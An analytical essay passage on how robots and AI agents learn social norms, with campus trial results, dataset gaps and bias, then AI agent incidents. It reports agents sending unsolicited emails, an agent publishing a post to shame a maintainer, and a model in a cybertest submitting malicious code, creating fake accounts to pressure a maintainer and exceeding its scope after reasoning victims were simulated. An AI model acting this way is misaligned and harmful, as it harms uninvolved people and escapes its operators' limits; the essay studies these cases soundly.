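The team ran this system and five others six times each in a crowded 150-metre corridor on a university campus. A supervisor paused the robot if it was about to hit something or tried to enter an off-limits car park.

| Method | Pauses to prevent a collision | Pauses at the car park | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 2 | 0 | 392 s |
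| Social force model | 3 | 13 | 352 s |
| Following people who walk the same way | 6 | 7 | 322 s |
| Imitating people in web videos | 15 | 9 | 403 s |
| Model picks a path, as in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* | 10 | 11 | 518 s |
| Model sets the costs (G2-Nav) | 0 | 0 | 278 s |

The G2-Nav robot was the fastest and the only one that needed no help. Liao's team used the same small model for the two systems that required a model. This may have put the path-picking method at a disadvantage, since its designers had trained a model specially for the job.

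However, the number of pauses is a poor measure of how politely a robot behaves. The method with the second-fewest pauses did not represent people, and it sometimes stopped abruptly in front of groups. Liao and colleagues describe their own robot giving way to a group and keeping clear of a swinging tool, but they did not ask the people in the corridor what they thought of it.

Speed is another limitation. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) reports that these models take between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds to answer, while a robot moving among people needs to update its plan about ten times a second. The model in the campus trial took four seconds on average. In that time, a robot moving at one metre per second and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second get almost ten metres closer.

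The G2-Nav system handles the model's delay by giving new objects a middling score until the model has assessed them, and by checking for sudden obstacles in the robot's path. In tests on recorded drives, the model's scores kept about four-fifths of their benefit when they arrived four seconds late, though a crowd outside a toilet can change a lot in that time.

The model also scores individual people and objects, but the norm against passing through a queue concerns the space between people. The model could protect that space by giving everyone in the queue a high score, but the robot would then stay unnecessarily far from the whole queue. A queue that runs past the edge of the picture may also be hard to recognise.

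*SocialNav-SUB* (2025) compared models' answers about such scenes with people's answers. In 15% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.0 gave an answer that no person had given. An open model called LLaVa-Next did so in 34% of cases. Gemini rarely described the robot as yielding to somebody, but in two out of three cases where it did, no person agreed. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The mistake about yielding would matter for any robot that has to show people whether it is waiting for them or stuck.

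### What the recordings leave out

The field studies suggest that robots need to sense much more than people's positions. A robot has to recognise a queue from how people are spaced and which way they face, and work out which bag belongs to whom. Brown and colleagues want a cleaning robot to distinguish somebody waiting in a queue from somebody standing idly outside a door with a lot of luggage, and to recognise people with particular roles, such as staff.

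Many training datasets lack this information. Of the 14 datasets of human movement that Gao and Huang listed in 2022, most recorded the paths people took, one recorded who belonged to which group, and none marked queues. The largest covered 42 million people at a single site. Software trained only on their paths would represent a man guarding suitcases as a stationary dot and a woman in a wheelchair as a moving dot.

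Rare situations have little influence even when the recordings include them. In the café example, the difference that raises the weight for splitting a group is 0.71 (73 in 100 minus 2 in 100). If only one recording in a thousand includes a queue, the average difference falls to 0.00071, and the weight rises a thousand times more slowly. Ziebart's training procedure also tends to keep weights small when there is little evidence for them. This guards against learning chance patterns, but it also keeps the weights small for norms that matter only occasionally.

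A robot that behaves correctly in 99.9% of encounters could still block every wheelchair user it meets at a kerb ramp. Developers can reduce this risk by staging rare situations, much as Kretzschmar's team used newspaper articles to create near-collisions. They can also report results separately for each kind of situation, so that thousands of easy encounters do not hide a failure at the ramp.

Skilled demonstrators make some situations even rarer. In the recordings that Liao's team used, a person drove the robot and anticipated trouble, so the check for sudden obstacles activated only about three times an hour, compared with about twenty when the robot drove itself. The system scored better without the check on one of the two measures of similarity to the human driver. Developers who used only that measure might have removed the check, which protects people from a late stop.

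### When copying people teaches the wrong lesson

Even perfect recordings of people would not show what people expect of robots. People in a queue will probably forgive a hurried traveller who slips through with an apologetic smile, but a floor-cleaning robot takes up more room and has no such excuse. Kretzschmar's team recognised that copying people is not always desirable and also let an operator teach the wheelchair by remote control. Its test with the animations measured whether paths looked human, which does not establish that they were polite.

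Shiomi's robot succeeded partly because it did more to avoid pedestrians than people normally do to avoid each other. The people who supplied its training data knew that the robot would not move, so they did all the avoiding, and the robot learned to move as they had. In the head-on test, it did most of the avoiding, and people preferred this.

Data from robots already in use could instead teach robots to violate norms. Pedestrians in Seoul and Amsterdam nearly always gave way, so software trained on those encounters could assign only a small penalty to driving straight at people.

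Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) argue in *From Learning to Relearning* that robots trained to imitate people may also repeat and amplify the unfair ways people treat one another. For example, pedestrians in the recordings might leave 1.2 metres for people in suits and 0.8 metres for street vendors. Because the method aims to match the recorded averages, software with a feature that separates the two groups will learn to leave vendors less room.

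Removing clothing from the list of features may not help, because the robot could use carrying goods or standing in one place as a substitute. Other biases start with the sensors. Hurtado's team cites a study in which vision software for self-driving cars made more errors recognising pedestrians with darker skin. A robot that detects some people later than others will also make room for them later, whatever cost function it uses.

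Hurtado and colleagues propose to keep checking the robot after it goes into use and to retrain it when its decisions show a systematic bias. They support this sensible precaution mainly with evidence from other kinds of software, such as face recognition. The check would still depend on human judgement, because a robot that consistently leaves more room for wheelchair users also treats groups differently, and somebody has to decide that this difference is fair. Hurtado and colleagues note that robot navigation has no standard measure of fairness.

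### Would more data be enough?

These problems may mostly disappear as datasets grow and general models improve, and the campus trial is good evidence for this. Liao's team used a ready-made model, and on the recorded drives its scores halved the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's, from 1.12 to 0.55 metres. The models were small to suit limited computing power. Larger models may well recognise queues and luggage more reliably, and faster ones would shorten the four-second delay.

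The robot that imitated people in web videos needed 24 pauses in the same trial, despite its large training set. This is only weak evidence against the optimistic view, because Liao's team describes the robot missing small wall fixtures, such as a pipe. That problem has more to do with precise steering than with norms, and better training might fix it.

A stronger objection is that the norms for robots are still unsettled. If people have not decided whether a delivery robot should wait for office workers at lunchtime, recordings cannot contain the answer. A general model can estimate what most people would say, but residents, shop owners and wheelchair users may disagree, and a company cannot settle that disagreement by collecting more video. More data will probably solve much of the problem of recognising what is going on, but someone still has to decide what the robot should do.

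### Does a robot need to have waited in a queue?

Brown and colleagues offer a more fundamental reason for doubt. People in an airport understand one another because they have mostly done the same things, and a robot lacks that shared experience. Someone who sees a traveller asleep across three chairs can guess that a flight is late, and anyone who has dragged a heavy suitcase knows why its owner is slow to move.

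The best evidence for this argument is that people need little help to understand unstated norms. The passengers outside the airport toilet understood without explanation why a man was standing there with two people's luggage. They could also have handled a situation they had never met, such as a passenger guarding a cello. An engineer who writes cost terms one at a time will not cover every situation that people can handle this way.

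People can understand situations they have never been in. A pedestrian who has never used a wheelchair can learn to keep a kerb ramp clear, perhaps from a single conversation with someone who has. Experience can also mislead, since people who have always stepped easily off kerbs may not notice that a ramp matters. People learn much of what they know about one another's needs by being told, and a language model learns from a vast number of such accounts. Brown's team accepts that programmers could supply some parts of the missing experience and perhaps simulate others.

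There may be little written about the most implicit norms, because people seldom describe what they take for granted. But they do complain when somebody jumps a queue or moves their bag, so even an unstated norm leaves some trace in text. A robot therefore probably does not need to have queued to learn not to drive through a queue. Lack of experience may explain why today's floor cleaners fail, but it does not prove that later robots must fail too.

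A fair test would put a robot with a current model outside a busy airport toilet for several months. Researchers could count how often it came between people and their bags, and compare that count with those for a new human cleaner and a robot that only avoids collisions. The test should include situations nobody had prepared the robot for, because that is where it should fail if Brown's argument is right.

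## What carries over to AI agents in general

Language models now help robots recognise queues, and they also run AI agents that have no body. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. It may send email, edit shared code or post on a forum, and each of these can affect people who did not ask to deal with it. Two episodes from the winter of 2025–26 give some idea of which lessons from robots in stations and on pavements apply to such agents.

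### A thank-you email and a rejected patch

The AI Village project gives AI agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch their screens. Around Christmas 2025, the goal was to do "random acts of kindness". According to the project's own account, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. After two of the programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents began working out how to ask for consent and built a prototype of an opt-in platform.

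Rob Pike, who helped design the programming language Go, received an email on Christmas Day that made him furious. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that it came from a "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and celebrated his achievements. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, received a similar message from Claude Haiku 4.5 and published a sarcastic reply.

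The developer Simon Willison published parts of the agent's log. To find Pike's email address, the agent had added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This reveals the email address of the change's author. The log also includes a check that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59.

The other episode began in February 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. The change responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small gain in speed (Willison, 2026). Projects generally use that label for jobs that suit newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code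 change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

*Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Shambaugh's summary of a "hit piece" published after he turned down an AI agent's code. He says the agent, whose owner is unknown, wrote it autonomously to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can know the agent acted autonomously without seeing its prompt. The AI Incident Database also lists the agent's deployer as unknown. The post attacked Shambaugh publicly either way, but it is good evidence of how agents act on their own only if nobody told this one to write it.

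### What the two settings have in common

Norms depend on place and activity online just as they do in an airport. The floor cleaner at the café treated a gap in the queue as free space, and the agent treated an email address in the record of a code change as available for contacting its author. Programmers attach their addresses so that others know who wrote what, and most would probably welcome a question about the code or a letter from a grateful reader. But neither custom covers an agent that uses those addresses to send hundreds of thank-you letters.

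The people affected had not agreed to any of this. Pike was a bystander, much like a commuter who has to walk round a delivery robot. Shambaugh was closer to a shopkeeper, because matplotlib accepts proposals from the public, but that doesn't invite anyone to attack the volunteer who reads them. Maintainers also do a kind of accommodation work. PC Gamer describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching matplotlib, and maintainers have to look at each piece before turning it down.

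A lack of complaints is as ambiguous for emails from AI agents as it is for robots on a pavement. Suppose the agents sent 300 thank-you emails, a number invented for this example, and only the four programmers named above objected. An operator who counted everyone else as satisfied would report an approval rate of almost 99%. But the other 296 would include people who deleted the email unread, people whose spam filter caught it, and people who were annoyed but too busy at Christmas to complain. Like pedestrians who step aside early, they would leave no record of a problem.

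A completed task can also hide the offence. The count of sent emails rose with each message, but it didn't measure kindness, just as a count of completed deliveries doesn't measure good navigation. The matplotlib case is subtler. If an easy issue is partly meant to give newcomers something to learn on, an agent that fixes it in minutes improves the code but takes away that chance to learn. A test of the code's speed would measure only the improvement.

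### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of what makes robots awkward in public, such as how close they come, the angle they approach from and where they halt, has no counterpart in software. An email cannot block a kerb ramp or force a mother to drag her child out of the way, and its recipient can deal with it whenever they like. But a robot can only be in one corridor at a time, while a single vague instruction led to hundreds of emails. Each email probably bothered its reader less than a badly timed robot would, but small disturbances add up much faster when sending another message takes almost no effort.

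Agents also have more time than robots, which can miss the right moment for a greeting by a second. Nobody would have noticed if the email to Pike had arrived an hour later, and the agent could have used that hour to check whether he welcomed such messages or to ask a person whether to send it. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker excuse for an unwanted email than for a robot's late stop.

It's also easier to find out who is responsible for a robot than for a software agent. Someone stuck behind a robot can look for a company name on its side or an attendant nearby, though some attendants in Seoul hid in doorways. Shambaugh had only the agent's account name and blog to go on. Disapproval works partly because it reaches somebody who can change things, and when an agent is anonymous, people don't know whom to complain to.

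The largest difference is that a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about norms, whereas a conventional floor cleaner has only its sensors and a planner. But the training text also includes descriptions and examples of people breaking norms. For example, many contributors have posted angry articles after a project rejected their work. A model that has learned how people usually respond to rejection has learned the angry responses as well as the polite ones.

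Knowing human etiquette also doesn't settle what people want from a machine. In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey complains that the email tried "to express an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever". The same words from a human admirer might have been clumsy but kind. Hickey objects that nobody was grateful, which better wording could not fix. He addressed his reply to the companies that sell AI, and Gizmodo describes Pike as a sceptic about the hype around language models, so both may have resented more than the email itself. They resemble the critics who oppose any delivery robot on their pavement, however well it drives.

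### Theories of appropriate conduct

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) ask how people manage to live together despite disagreeing about fundamental things. Part of their answer is that people share a sense of what is appropriate, which varies between friends, family and the office. Among strangers, this shared sense comes from norms. They define a norm as behaviour encouraged by a widespread custom of approval and disapproval, so their definition is based on how people react, whereas Bicchieri's is based on what people expect of one another.

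Their definition of an implicit norm is stricter than the one in earlier sections. Under it, people agree on particular cases but have no standard way of putting the rule into words, as with how close to stand to someone while talking. If that is right, AI agents would learn proxemics poorly from text alone but would learn email manners better, because people have written a great deal about them.

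Leibo and colleagues model human decisions as pattern completion, in which the brain fills in a likely continuation of the situation so far, much as a language model continues a text. On this basis, they think a single standard of conduct for AI systems in every setting would please nobody, since swearing is acceptable in an app for writing comedy but not in one for teaching kindergarten. They would prefer many different systems that communities can adapt to their own customs.

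In 2016, AI safety researchers discussed a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and thought it would be hard to specify the common sense this requires. Leibo and colleagues reply that a language model can already identify which object probably has an owner, and that a designer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They expect such a system to fail like an actor who forgets which part to play, rather than through the indifference to side effects that the earlier researchers feared.

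The two episodes fit this prediction fairly well. The emails read like fan letters and the blog post like a complaint from a wronged contributor. Both are familiar kinds of human writing, used in the wrong setting. But a matching pattern is easy to find after the event, so this is a weak test of the theory.

Another theory concerns rules that seem pointless. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules from "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. They argue that silly rules make a group's system of norms more robust. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) summarises their computational experiment. When members became less confident that their group could enforce its important rules, groups that also had silly rules kept more of their members,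 as long as the silly rules were not too burdensome to follow.

Silly rules give people more chances to see whether a group enforces its rules. Suppose a forum bans malicious code, and the ban matters in one conversation out of a hundred. A newcomer who reads ten conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing whether it is enforced (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the forum also requires a certain title format, and this rule comes up in one conversation out of five, the chance is 89% for that rule (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Members who correct titles will probably deal with malicious code too.

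On this theory, an agent that ignores trivial rules without consequence does more damage than the rules' importance would suggest, because onlookers learn that nobody is enforcing them. The evidence comes from simulated groups, and no one has measured such a loss of confidence among programmers or commuters. The theory still gives agents a practical reason to follow easy rules they don't understand. For example, reserving an easy issue for human beginners may seem pointless when an agent could finish it at once, and the agent may have no way to determine the rule's purpose.

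That reason has limits, because customs can be unfair in offices as well as on pavements. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work more often than men, and that others ask them to more often. An agent that followed custom when choosing who should take the minutes would continue this imbalance.

Another approach treats competence with norms as one or more skills. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who work on robots, distinguish between having norms, judging conduct by them, acting on them and communicating about them. An agent could do well at one of these and badly at another. Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on silly rules, uses the term normative competence for the ability to work out what a particular group enforces and comply with it. She and her colleagues argue that no amount of knowledge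 from training can replace this ability, because groups differ and their norms change.

### Testing whether models understand norms

*EgoNormia* (2025) tested how well vision-language models understand physical social norms in first-person videos. The models did worse than humans, even though they were good at recognising what was in the picture. Most of their errors were in judging what was sensible under the norms and in deciding which norm should take priority. Giving them relevant examples improved their answers. AI has advanced enormously since these tests in early 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. This kind of error is still worth checking for, because an agent told to be kind to strangers also has to weigh kindness against leaving them alone.

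Tests of this kind measure what a model already knows. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn rules they had never met. A new agent worked on difficult exam questions alongside two established agents, which shared their reasoning if the newcomer followed a hidden rule and answered "No response" if it broke the rule. The researchers made up the 48 rules or adapted them from an existing test. One rule was to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble".

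This is similar to what happens to a robot when people quietly walk away. The newcomer can tell from the refusal that something was wrong but not what, so it has to find the rule by comparing its messages with those of the others.

With only a record of the last ten discussions to go on, newcomers mostly failed to follow the rules, even when a leading model such as Claude Sonnet was doing the work. They also got fewer than 30% of the exam questions right. The researchers then added a separate component whose job was to adapt the newcomer's message to the group's norms. They tried four designs:

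- editing the message to look like the group's messages;
- writing down a suspected rule and then applying it;
- comparing accepted messages with refused ones to find the difference;
- keeping track of what each member of the group seemed to believe about the rule.

These components helped a good deal, but how much depended on the type of rule and the model behind the component.

The team gave the established agents personal habits unrelated to the rule, such as writing everything in lower case or scattering exclamation marks. The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more it also copied these habits. In one case, the group required only a certain symbol, but the rule the component wrote down also included requirements for triangles and the words "side" and "velmish".

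Children copy pointless actions too, often because they take them to be norms. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer of these actions when copying had a downside. To test whether agents would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before the answer. Most newcomers did not become more selective. With the strongest model tested, Gemma 4 31B, both the exam scores and the rate of following the rule fell by more than half. The word limit may explain some of the fall in exam scores, since it left less room for reasoning.

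The experiment put agents at an unusual disadvantage. The rules were deliberately meaningless, so wide reading did not help, and the agents who enforced them never explained anything. The newcomer was also a small model, and larger models only revised its messages. In a real project, an agent could read the contributor guidelines or ask. The result matters most for unwritten local customs, where an agent might copy the tone of the loudest member and miss the rule that gets people banned.

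AI Village reports that the agents that sent the thank-you emails changed their behavior after people objected in words. This is only one episode, and the people running the project could also have influenced the change. But a language model can use a complaint that gives a reason much more easily than it can use silence.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can judge a situation correctly when asked about it and still behave badly in it. The clearest recent evidence involves conduct more serious than bad manners. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts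 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that a model assigned to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. This rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary office assistant would exceed its scope.

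In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These problems were especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the team found similar results in models from other companies.

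This finding counts against the more optimistic part of Leibo and colleagues' prediction. A mistaken belief that everyone is simulated could be explained as confusion about the situation. That explanation fits less well when a model attacks even though its own answer to a direct question acknowledges the harm. Whatever the cause, the model had this knowledge available but did not act on it.

An agent that sends strangers an unwanted email may have misjudged what they would like. Nothing about the email suggests that the agent would have sent malicious code, so treating the two as the same kind of failure would be a mistake. The point about measurement does carry over. A high score on questions about norms shows only that a model can answer them. Finding out whether an agent leaves strangers alone requires watching what it does when contacting them would help with its task.

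Bicchieri's account of norms suggests one reason why the gap between knowing norms and following them could be wide for agents. People also break norms they know, but they comply partly because they expect others to disapprove if they don't. A person who emailed hundreds of strangers or insulted a maintainer in public would have to live with the reputation. An agent has no such stake unless its training or its operator provides a substitute.

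### Written rules or trained judgement

Companies that build agents have to decide how much good conduct to spell out and how much to leave to a model's judgement. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and an update on 29 October 2026 removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes considering the circumstances of people affected by the model's actions and following relevant social and professional norms. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists the principles on social norms among the new material. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

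According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes clear rules as predictable and easy to evaluate, but states that they "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement "can adapt to novel situations".

A rule against emailing strangers would have prevented the thank-you emails, and anyone could check whether an agent had obeyed it. But it would also stop an agent from warning a maintainer about a dangerous security flaw. An agent using good judgement would send the warning and skip the thank-you email, but its operator would have to trust it to tell the two apart, with no simple way to check beforehand.

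In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. He thinks the update, if anything, widened this difference. He also criticises many of its new examples because every consideration in them points to the same answer, which teaches a model little about hard cases. An example about bystanders would be more useful if it had reasons on both sides, such as one where an agent has a good fix for an issue that a project has reserved for people.

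Some of the changes Mowshowitz describes matter a great deal to bystanders. A rule at the Spec's highest level, which users cannot override, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule addresses the sort of reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues found in Mythos 5. But OpenAI also moved a separate principle, on controlling and communicating side effects, down to the level that users can override. An AI model he consulted predicted that this would change little in practice, and the Spec's other limits on harm still apply. Even so, it is odd to let users waive this protection, because side effects mostly fall on other people.

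OpenAI has a serious argument for putting users and developers in charge. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a chain of command that runs through OpenAI, developers and users, which leaves out bystanders. Pike could not instruct the agent that wrote to him, just as a pedestrian cannot reprogram a delivery robot, so his interests counted only as far as someone in charge had provided for them. The new default on social norms partly fills that gap.

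How well it does so depends on training as well as wording. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The recent episodes don't show that either company's approach is better. The thank-you emails and the AISI incident both involved Anthropic's models, but the emails came before the 2026 constitution, and AISI's researchers saw similar problems in models from other companies.

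*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes treating many rules as stored results of earlier reasoning about what the people affected could agree to. An agent would normally follow the stored rule, which takes little effort, and return to the reasoning when circumstances change. A sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may no longer matter once the emergency is over, for example. The agent might consider what would happen if everyone did the same, or what the people affected would accept if they could bargain over it. Either consideration would have counted against sending hundreds of thank-you emails.

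The weak point is that an agent can persuade itself that circumstances have changed. Mythos 5 did something like this when it concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It would be safer to let an agent hold back on its own judgement, but require it to ask a person before setting aside a rule that protects someone else. For example, if a maintainer refused an agent's code, the agent could tell its user and leave the maintainer alone, without having to work out whether the refusal was fair.
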